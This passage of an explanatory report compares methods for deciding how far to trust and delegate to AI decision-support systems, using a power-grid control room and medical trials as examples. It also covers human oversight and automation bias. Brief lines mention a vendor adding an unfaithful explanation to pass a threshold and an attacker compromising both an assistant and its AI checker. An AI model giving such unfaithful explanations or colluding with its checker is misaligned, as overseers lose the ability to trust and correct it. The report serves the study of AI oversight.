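B = 7w + 7.5(1 − w)

A is 3 points ahead on capability and 3 points behind on the rest, so it wins only if the control room gives capability more weight than the other four criteria put together (w > 1/2).

This method is useful because it makes people state their priorities, but the weights mean little without the scales. If the evaluators stretch the capability scale so that B's 7 becomes a 4 and A keeps its 10, A is now 6 points ahead on capability and wins with any capability weight above one third, even though neither assistant has changed. Someone who prefers A could therefore make it win by changing a scale, without changing the weights.

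A high score can also make up for a dangerously low one. If capability has a weight of 0.6, A beats B by 7.8 to 7.2. If A's robustness score then fell from 6 to 1, A would still win, by 7.3 to 7.2. The control room would then buy an assistant that works very well in normal conditions but fails in a storm.

### Why adding assurance counts evidence twice

Assurance is confidence in claims about the other criteria, so evidence for it has often already affected their scores. Suppose B's developers prove that its recommendations respect every line limit as long as demand stays within 5% of the forecast. The evaluators might count that proof three times, raising B's robustness score because its recommendations withstand changes in demand, its soundness score because the method was a proof, and its assurance score because a proof is strong evidence.

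Weak evidence can also count more than once. If A's developers tested it on only 50 storms, cautious evaluators might lower its scores for both robustness and assurance.

The assurance scores can affect the choice. Without them, A averages 5 on the remaining three criteria and B averages 7.3, so A wins once capability has more than about 44% of the weight, instead of 50%.

But if assurance were left out, a score from 50 tests would count as much as one from 50,000. The control room can use assurance to decide how far to trust each of the other scores. With so few storm tests, A's 6 for robustness might be anything from 3 to 9, while B's 7 might be between 6 and 8. A cautious buyer would compare the lower ends, 3 and 6, as it would compare upper bounds on the rates of severe failure.

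### Thresholds

A threshold is a minimum score that a system must meet on one criterion, regardless of how it scores on the others. If the threshold is 5 on every criterion, A fails on explainability and assurance and is ruled out, however heavily capability is weighted. The control room can then choose among the remaining systems by capability or price.

Vendors can also use thresholds to see what to improve. More testing might raise A's assurance score without any change to the product, but a better explainability score would probably require a new screen.

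However, a threshold of 5 rejects a score of 4.9 and accepts 5.1, even if two evaluators would often disagree by a whole point. Several thresholds together can also exclude most products. If a typical product has an 80% chance of meeting each of five thresholds, and the chances are independent, only about a third of products meet them all. A threshold of 8 would exclude B as well as A. The engineers would then continue to do the task by hand, which is the wrong result if they cause more blackouts than B would.

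Each threshold therefore needs a reason that comes from the task. "Engineers reject at least 16 of 20 planted errors within eight minutes" is much easier to defend and test than "at least 5 for explainability". For drafting shift reports, the control room might not need an explainability threshold at all. The control room should set the thresholds before anyone sees the scores, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the option they prefer.

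### The delegation matrix in HAIF

A matrix makes the decision task by task instead of once for the whole product. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes one for project teams that share their work with AI. The team rates each task on four points: how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has performed on this type of task so far. The matrix then gives one of five results:

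| Result | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-restricted | Nothing | All the work |
| Tier 1 | Supports a person | Do the work and check it as they go |
| Tier 2 | Produces the output | Review all of it before use |
| Tier 3 | Produces the output | Check a sample afterwards, 20% at first |
| Tier 4 | Works alone within set limits | Handle exceptions and carry out audits |

With plausible ratings, a control room might get these results:

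| Task | Well defined? | Verifiable? | Consequence of error | AI's record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the shift report | High | High | Low | Established | Tier 3 |
| Forecast tomorrow's overloads | High | Medium | Medium | Established | Tier 2 |
| Choose a switching action | Medium | Medium | High | Established | Tier 1 |
| Choose a switching action, with a new assistant | Medium | Medium | High | Unproven | AI-restricted |
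| Send the command | High | High | High | Mature | Tier 2 |

An AI that is new to a task starts as unproven, however well it does on other tasks. Assistant A's capability score of 10 would therefore not count until it had a record in the control room. If an error would be very serious, the matrix never allows more than Tier 2.

An AI needs at least three work cycles to move from Tier 1 to Tier 2, five more to reach Tier 3 and another eight to reach Tier 4. It must also keep its error rate below a limit and make no critical errors. After a critical error, any team member can demote it immediately, without formal approval. Bara made promotion slower than demotion to counter the pressure to delegate too much too early.

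These numbers, which Bara describes as reasoned estimates that still need calibration, are too small for high-stakes work. If a cycle lasts two weeks, a control room that acts on 2,000 recommendations a year would act on about 230 in three cycles. By the 3/n rule, seeing no severe failures in those 230 would rule out only a rate of severe failure above about 1.3%.

The matrix has other gaps. Bara allows an AI's record on a task to improve only through evidence from lower tiers. But if errors would be serious, an unproven AI may not take part at all, so it can never build a record. A control room could get around this by testing the assistant in a simulator or recording its advice without acting on it. The matrix also doesn't account for how much time is available. It allows the AI to prepare a breaker command if a person reviews it first, but the engineer may have only seconds to do so.

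The matrix also does not settle every case. Bara illustrates the matrix with a hypothetical software team that needs a script for moving live customer data. Errors would be serious, and the AI's record on such work is still limited. The nearest row would rule out using AI, but the team puts the task in Tier 1.

HAIF has no separate ratings for explainability, soundness or robustness. Verifiability partly replaces them, since someone who can check a result completely has less need to know how the AI reached it. HAIF also requires a named person to be accountable for every output, whatever the tier, and requires people to regularly do delegated work without AI to keep their skills.

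### Levels of authority in European aviation

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes its four levels of AI authority:

| Level | Role of the AI | Control room equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Software that sorts old measurements for an archive |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decision | An assistant that ranks remedies |
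| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | An assistant that sends commands while an engineer watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A system that runs a substation with nobody watching |

The level doesn't decide whether a system is acceptable. EASA wants the amount of evidence to match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the AI. For example, an AI tool used by an approved aviation company may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool must be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. An independent check can therefore make up for weak evidence about a tool, but a high capability score can't.

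EASA groups its requirements under AI assurance, transparency and explainability, human oversight, and ethics. It wants authorities to consider these together instead of as separate checklists, and it wants explanations to suit the situation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter and in effect sets a minimum level of explainability. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the association wants AI systems to be open to scrutiny and considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions.

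The rules that would put this framework into law are still drafts. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a proposal with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers AI that assists people or works with them, roughly Levels 1 and 2. EASA wrote it in response to the section of the EU AI Act that contains the articles on transparency, human oversight and robustness. A second proposal, due in 2026, is meant to apply these standards to individual areas of aviation, according to Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, but as of 10 September EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

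EASA also released a new version of its concept paper in June 2026, again as a draft, and took comments until 12 August. The new version adds Level 3, in which the user may be somewhere else or not present at all (EASA, 2026). It also covers reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic.

The criteria can't have the same weights at every level of authority. At Level 3, there may be nobody there to read an explanation in time to act on it, so safety during the operation has to come from robustness, sound checks and automatic safeguards. Developers and accident investigators still need explanations.

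### Sorting tasks by the kind of evidence

Tan's method, which splits a job into units, avoids scores altogether. For each unit, Tan asks a series of questions and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. Does an established tool already do the work, with nothing worthwhile for AI to add? If so, keep the tool.
2. Can AI contribute usefully, and do the rules allow it? If not, people do the work without AI.
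3. May an AI's output become the final product? If not, the AI only advises, and an authorised person produces the result.
4. Is there an approved formal rule and a sound automatic check for it? If so, an output that passes the check goes through.
5. Is there an approved rule and a statistical test, calibrated on many similar cases? If so, an output that scores high enough goes through.
6. If none of these applies, an authorised person accepts or rejects each AI draft.

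In a power grid control room, existing software would keep calculating the current in each line. If the formal rule covered everything that matters, including voltage, switching actions proposed by an AI could be checked automatically. Until the rule does, an engineer would have to accept or reject each proposal. Management might not let an AI decide whose power to cut, but could still let it advise the person who decides.

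Tan doesn't rank these arrangements, because they guarantee different things. A sound check guarantees that every accepted output meets the formal rule. A calibrated test limits the error rate over many similar cases but guarantees nothing about any one of them. A person's approval guarantees only that someone with authority made the decision, which may be wrong. A proof about line temperature isn't necessarily better than good statistics about blackouts, because it covers a much narrower question.

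In Tan's 17-unit wing study, only one unit used an automatic check to accept AI output. Six kept existing tools, four had a person accept or reject AI drafts, and in six the AI only advised. None used a statistical test, because a single wing part doesn't provide many similar cases.

Tan referred the stress results to an engineer even though they were well within their limits. Engineers calculate stress by dividing a part into thousands of small elements, and the answer should settle as the elements get smaller. For one component, increasing the number of elements from 12,152 to 47,046 raised the calculated stress from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals. That was still little more than half of the 469 allowed before the metal yields, but the increase was 26% of the final figure, and Tan had set a limit of 5% for such changes in advance. The buckling calculation passed because it met its required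 margin and barely changed with smaller elements.

The stress result might well have passed under a weighted sum because its safety margin was large. Tan's rule excluded the margin until the calculation had settled, since an unsettled figure might keep rising.

The study also exposed a gap in the rule. Tan had excluded the area where the model clamps the part, expecting a misleading peak in stress there, but the highest remaining stress appeared at the other end, where the model applies the load. A later check found almost no change in the middle of the part, which suggests the problem was confined to the ends. Tan recorded the gap but left the rule and the verdict unchanged, because rewriting a rule after seeing the result would defeat its purpose.

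The method still relies on judgement. Someone has to decide whether AI adds anything worthwhile, and two teams might split the same job differently. The method also gives no guarantee for the job as a whole, even if every unit meets its own requirement.

### Letting the AI take only the cases it is sure about

All of these methods can assign different tasks to people and AI. A control room can also divide a single task case by case. In selective deferral, the AI handles the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. The results are measured by coverage, which is the share of cases the AI handles, and the error rate, which is the share of those cases it gets wrong.

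Suppose that an AI and a team of engineers each work through the same 1,000 cases:

| Cases, by the AI's confidence | Number | AI errors | Engineers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 500 | 2 | 9 |
| Less confident | 300 | 14 | 9 |
| Least confident | 200 | 34 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 30 |

Giving the AI only the 500 cases in which it is most confident reduces total errors from 30 to 23. At this 50% coverage, the AI makes 2 errors, a rate of 0.4%, and the engineers make 21 on the rest. If the AI also takes the next 300 cases, coverage rises to 80%, its error rate to 2% and total errors to 28. A comparison of averages would rule the AI out, because it makes more errors than the engineers overall.

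A vendor should report both the AI's error rate and the share of cases it accepts, because an AI that accepts only one very easy case a year could have an error rate of zero and still be useless.

The calculation also assumes that engineers do as well on the difficult cases when they no longer see any easy ones. They might do worse, because easy cases give them practice and a rest.

Deferral works only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, and it may not be. The Go program KataGo, for example, was confident of winning until shortly before it lost. Testers therefore have to measure errors among the cases the AI accepts. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 299 accepted cases without an error, so the full sample, which includes deferred cases, has to be larger, as Tan points out. If the AI accepts half the cases, the full sample would be about 600 cases, or about 60,000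 to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, tested a related arrangement on more than 105,000 women. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the AI's findings. *The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026:

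| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings. The trial mainly tested whether more cancers would appear between screenings, since these include tumours that screening had missed. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial had set a limit of 20% higher in advance, so it showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by that standard, but not that it reduced these cancers.

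At least one radiologist read every examination, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. MASAI is good evidence for using AI to decide where a second reader is needed, but it can't show what would happen with no reader. It also tested only one AI product in one part of Sweden. Some of the additional cancers screening found might never have caused harm.

None of the three frameworks has been through a comparable field test. Bara acknowledges that nobody has evaluated HAIF in the field, and Tan's method has one case study, which Tan ran. EASA (2025) reports that it has explored its guidance with companies, including Boeing on a system that taxis aircraft automatically and Lufthansa Group on a language model that helps with troubleshooting. Such projects can show whether companies can follow the guidance, but not whether following it prevents accidents.

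### What practitioners want

People who would work with these systems tend to put human control and reliability first. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) reports a survey sent to 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. Twenty-seven people started it and 25 finished. Of the 27, 17 were analog astronauts and 8 had flown in space.

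The survey described four situations: managing life support, doing routine checks, repairing a faulty carbon dioxide filter and responding to a hole in the hull. Respondents generally preferred an AI that carries out commands under supervision, and none preferred full autonomy. In at least one situation, 23 of 25 wanted the AI to be right at least 99% of the time. Up to 21 of 25 wanted its decisions to be fully explainable, and nearly all wanted a person to always be able to override it.

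The respondents accepted only minimal risk from AI failures in life support, navigation and emergencies, but more of them tolerated moderate or severe risk in scientific experiments. This supports setting thresholds task by task, as HAIF and Tan do, instead of using one set of weights for the whole spacecraft.

The survey is less useful for setting the thresholds. An AI that is right 99% of the time could make 20 errors in 2,000 decisions. Anderson also reports each preference separately, so the results don't show what respondents would give up to get an explanation. They might have answered differently if asked to choose between an explainable AI that fails once in 100 emergencies and an unexplained one that fails once in 10,000.

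The sample is also small. Anderson calculates a margin of error of 17.6 percentage points, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and the respondents volunteered. Anderson argues that the results generalise to other astronauts because the respondents have a range of experience, but that claim is too strong when only a fifth of the people invited answered.

EASA asked European aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Their average acceptance rating was 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds rejected at least one use. They worried about the limits of AI performance, privacy, accountability, safety and the loss of human skills. A strong majority wanted robust regulation and supervision.

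The result of 4.4 is only slightly above the middle of a scale from 1 to 7, though EASA describes it as cautious optimism. EASA's announcement doesn't state how many people answered. Respondents judged whole scenarios, so their answers don't show how much weight they would give to explainability or robustness.

Both surveys measure what people say they want. In experiments, explanations have often led people to accept wrong advice more often, so strong demand for explanations is not evidence that they make an operation safer.

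### When leaders may waive explainability

A fixed threshold for explainability would exclude a system that nobody can explain, even if all the other evidence favoured it. There is a good argument for letting a senior leader make an exception, provided the leader knows the risk.

People want explanations for practical reasons, such as catching errors. If a sound check already catches nearly all dangerous outputs, an explanation may help catch very few more, while refusing to use the system could lead to deaths. In some emergencies, nobody has time to read an explanation. Some respondents in Anderson's survey noted that explanations may not always be feasible in real time. Anderson suggests studying a compromise in which the crew sees a minimal explanation at the time and detailed records are available afterwards.

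A leader can also consider circumstances that no one foresaw when the threshold was set, such as a hospital losing half its radiologists. And if no exceptions are possible, a vendor or manager may add a plausible but unfaithful explanation to meet the threshold. An open waiver is more honest, because operators then know that they have no reliable explanation.

The argument doesn't extend to assurance, because the leader can knowingly accept a risk only if there is good evidence of how large it is. Assistant A scored 4 for explainability and 3 for assurance, both below the threshold of 5. A leader might reasonably accept the 4, but the 3 means nobody knows how often A fails. If more testing raised A's assurance score to 8 and confirmed that it rarely fails, a waiver for explainability would let the control room use its most capable candidate.

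There are two strong objections to a waiver. The leader who signs it seldom bears the risk, which falls on patients or on people who lose electricity. Test results can also mislead in ways that an explanation might reveal, as they did for Epic's first sepsis model because of how the company defined sepsis. A waiver is therefore hardest to justify when people disagree about what the tests should measure.

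US federal agencies already have a procedure for such exceptions. A 2025 White House memorandum, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, such as testing before use and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice in writing for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Explainability isn't one of those practices, but a control room could use the same procedure to waive an explainability requirement.

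Such a waiver should name the person responsible, state which safeguards replace the explanation, and cover one version of the system, one task and a limited period. The control room should still keep full records of each decision for accident investigators. In the EU, managers can waive only their own rules, not the transparency that the AI Act requires of high-risk systems.

Leaders may also start signing waivers out of habit. If a control room's leaders renew the same waiver three times, either the threshold is too strict for the task or they have stopped taking it seriously. Someone who doesn't depend on the system should find out which before the leaders renew it again.

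## Giving the human overseer a job that can be done

Leaders who waive explainability often name human oversight as the replacement safeguard. Human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, correct, override or stop a system. These arrangements help only if the person has a definite job and can do it, and an instruction to "keep a human in the loop" doesn't define that job.

### Four reasons for oversight

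A control room might want an engineer to oversee its assistant for four reasons:

| Reason | Shortfall that supports it | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Catch errors before they do harm | Weak assurance, or automatic checks that miss some kinds of error | Time and an independent way to check the output |
| Take over after a failure | Limited robustness, such as an assistant that can't handle ice storms | Early warning and recent practice |
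| Answer for the outcome | None: someone must answer even for an excellent system, though poor explainability makes this harder | Real authority over the system, and records of what it did |
| Decide what the system should aim at | Poor specification fidelity, because the formal rule misses something people want | Knowledge of what people want, and the power to change the rule |

Different people can do these jobs. Ghanem describes an operator who approves individual actions, a supervisor who sets limits and can stop the system, and an accountable owner who decides what the system must achieve and answers for the results. In Ghanem's view, software and other AI models can do much of the work of catching errors. People still have to set the aims, answer for the outcome and keep the power to halt everything. That power matters most when an attacker has compromised both the assistant and the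 AI that checks it.

None of those three functions requires a person to approve every action. But Ghanem writes about software security, where engineers can often reverse a bad change, and accepts that physical systems need separate treatment. Nobody can reverse a blackout, so the case for approving actions one by one is stronger in a control room.

An organisation that confuses these reasons may think it has a safeguard when it doesn't. For example, a hospital might require a doctor to sign each diagnosis so that someone is accountable for it, and then assume that the doctor also catches the AI's errors. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who rubber-stamps automated outputs provides no meaningful oversight, even if nothing can happen without their approval.

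### The less an AI explains, the harder it is to check

An AI that nobody can explain seems to need human checking most, yet it gives the checker the least information to work with. If an AI assistant recommends opening a breaker without giving a reason, an engineer who disagrees can't tell whether the recommendation is a mistake or is based on something the engineer missed.

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, users defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Human review is therefore likely to be weakest on hard-to-verify outputs, where the organisation relies on it most.

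A control room can avoid this problem if the engineer checks the recommendation itself instead of the reasoning behind it. The simulator shows what opening the breaker would do, even if the AI gives no reason for opening it. A doctor has no such simulator for a prediction that a patient will die within a year, so if the AI doesn't explain the prediction, the doctor can only compare the AI's record with their own. If the AI's record is better, overriding it on instinct will usually make the result worse. If nobody knows the AI's record, the system lacks assurance, and having a doctor review its predictions doesn't fix that.

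Human review can make up for a missing explanation when the reviewer has another way to check the output. Otherwise, the organisation needs stronger testing, a sound automatic check or a narrower task for the AI. It may still want a person to be accountable for the result, but it shouldn't count that person as a check.

A convincing reason for a wrong answer can also be worse than no reason. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors dermatology questions. The doctors first answered alone, then saw the answer and cited sources of an AI called CORA, and could change their answers. In 48 cases the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one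 did.

### When checking adds errors

A reviewer can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose that the AI errs at rate e, and that the person catches and corrects a share d of its errors but wrongly overrides a share f of its correct outputs. The error that remains is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

If an engineer catches half of the errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs, the results are:

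| AI's error rate | Errors the engineer misses | Errors the engineer adds | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.95% | 3.45% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.98% | 1.98% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.995% | 1.245% |

The engineer clearly helps when the AI's error rate is 5%, makes almost no difference at 2% and more than doubles the error rate at 0.5%. In general, a check reduces errors only if e is greater than f/(d + f), which is about 1.96% here. With the best AI in the table, an engineer who still catches half the errors helps only if they wrongly override fewer than one in 400 correct outputs.

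Chanda and colleagues report counts that give real values for the formula. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, so e was 12.5%. The doctors' final answer was right in 31 of those 92, so d was 34%. Their final answer was wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so f was about 10%. The formula gives a remaining error of 17.4%.

With CORA's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but CORA alone would have scored 87.5%. With these values of d and f, the doctors would have improved on CORA's answers only if CORA had been wrong more than about 24% of the time.

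Other medical trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two in which doctors used GPT-4. In the first, access to the model didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, doctors with access handled patient care better but took longer, and they didn't reliably beat GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements helped doctors, but neither reliably beat the AI alone.

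The formula counts every error equally, which is wrong for high-stakes work. Suppose that an assistant makes 500 errors in 100,000 recommendations, 10 of them severe. An engineer catches half of the ordinary errors and nine of the ten severe ones, and still wrongly overrides 1% of correct recommendations. If each wrong override causes only an ordinary error, and a severe failure does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the results are:

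| | Assistant alone | With the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 490 | 1,240 |
| Severe failures | 10 | 1 |
| Total harm | 100,490 | 11,240 |

Total errors more than double, but harm falls by 89%. If control room managers judged the engineer by accuracy, they would remove a person who prevents nine blackouts.

This result assumes that engineers are better at catching severe failures than ordinary ones. An instruction to black out a city is easy to spot, but a voltage collapse may be as hard for the engineer to foresee as for the assistant. The result also assumes that wrong overrides are harmless. The engineer makes 995 of them, and if 10 caused blackouts, the check would do more harm than good. The control room should therefore measure how many severe errors engineers catch and make sure that rejecting a recommendation leads to a safe alternative. It could also tell engineers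 to reject advice only when they expect serious harm, which should lower f.

### Trials of automation bias

The value of d depends heavily on automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, regards a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of its size. In that study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

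| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but wrong advice still cut the accuracy of the most experienced group almost by half.

Training may not prevent it either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored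 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group without AI, and doctors who received flawed advice also missed out on three correct recommendations, so part of the gap may reflect lost help instead of bias. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure a baseline, and wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below it. In another study, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026).

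Adding cues about the AI's reliability has shown some benefit. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 AI-trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which cue helped. The traffic light would also help less in real use if the three models made the same mistakes as the AI they were rating.

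The most encouraging figures come from lung pathology. In a randomised crossover trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that the AI showed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that pathologists adopted the error with harmful results in only 12 of these. Pathologists can check the prediction against the tissue in front of them, which may explain part of the difference from the other studies.

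In most of these trials, researchers planted far more errors than a control room would see. People have reason to become suspicious of an assistant that is wrong in half of its cases, but almost none if it makes a dangerous recommendation once in 10,000. Engineers might therefore do worse than the doctors, or they might do better because they have to face the consequences. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most writing on the subject either reports controlled studies of artificial tasks or is largely conceptual, so there is little evidence from real workplaces.

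### Losing the skill to take over

Taking over from a failed assistant requires different skills from checking its advice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted the irony that automation leaves people responsible for exceptional failures but takes away the routine work that would have prepared them. If the assistant hands control back twice a year and 20 engineers share the shifts, each engineer takes over about once in ten years, probably during a storm.

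The best-known recent evidence of such skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to detect growths but used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

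The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several differences, but Zhou thinks some bias probably remains. Budzyń's team also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

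| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Their results before and after that period did not differ significantly once adjusted for patients and other factors. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any point.

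The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Polish results imply that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% (interval 11% to 47%). For the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7% (interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise). A true fall of between 11% and 24% would fit both, although the studies measured slightly different things. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a third study, describes a reassuring signal that doctors learn from the AI over time. Nobody yet knows whether engineers would lose skill, so a control room should measure how well its engineers work without the assistant before introducing it and every year afterwards.

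### Who takes the blame

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made the best-known case against relying on oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 such policies and found that people can't reliably do what the policies require, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

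The trials of automation bias mostly support Green's first point, although the pathology results show that people can sometimes resist an AI's errors. That variation is a good reason to demand evidence for each use, as Green does. Green's argument is weaker against the other reasons for oversight, because people's poor performance at spotting wrong outputs doesn't show that they should stop deciding what a system is for.

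In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure even when the operator had little control. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

The fatal Uber crash of 2018 fits this description. The safety driver was looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver neglected her job, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that usually drove itself, and people are known to be bad at this kind of work.

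Other philosophers think that human responsibility can survive automation if designers plan for it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on autonomous weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical basis in 2018, drawing on a theory that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. They set two conditions, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises:

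- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to people's reasons.
- **Tracing:** someone can trace the behaviour back to a person who understood the system and could influence it.

An assistant that protects power lines by cutting power to a hospital fails the tracking condition, because it doesn't respond to the reason people want electricity. The tracing condition fails if nobody with authority over the system, including the engineer who signs off on the action, knows that the simulator leaves out voltage.

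This account avoids much of Green's criticism because it doesn't require someone to approve each output. A system could meet both conditions without anyone watching at the time, if its designers had built in the right reasons and an informed person had set its limits. The account also explains what is wrong with a moral crumple zone, in which blame falls on someone who lacked the understanding or influence that tracing requires.

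The main weakness is that the conditions are hard to test. Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised the idea as subjective. A control room can make the second condition more concrete by asking the person who would be accountable for a blackout to explain the assistant's known weaknesses and show that they can change its limits.

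### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the summary in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, overseers must know what the system can and can't do, guard against automation bias and read the output correctly. They must also be able to reject or reverse that output and to halt the system. Article 14 doesn't require a person to be present for each decision.

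These duties fall on the companies that develop a system or put it on the market. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a separate provision, Article 26, requires organisations that use a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary skills and enough authority. A control room could therefore have an excellent stop button from its vendor and still break the law by leaving an untrained night shift in charge of it.

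These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and delayed them, as THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) also reports. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include electricity supply and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until late 2027, a buyer who wants real human oversight has to write it into the contract.

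The provision on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to trust the system's results too readily. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course in evaluating AI critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the provision into more practical questions, such as whether the system offers several alternatives instead of a single prediction and whether more than one person oversees each case. A control room could also test how many of 20 planted errors its engineers catch.

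McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, objects that nobody specifies who the overseer is or how to enforce the requirement for one, and that AI systems penalise the person who is supposed to override them. McClune also mentions a report that several contractors who graded answers from OpenAI's models lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

### Why financial regulators questioned human review

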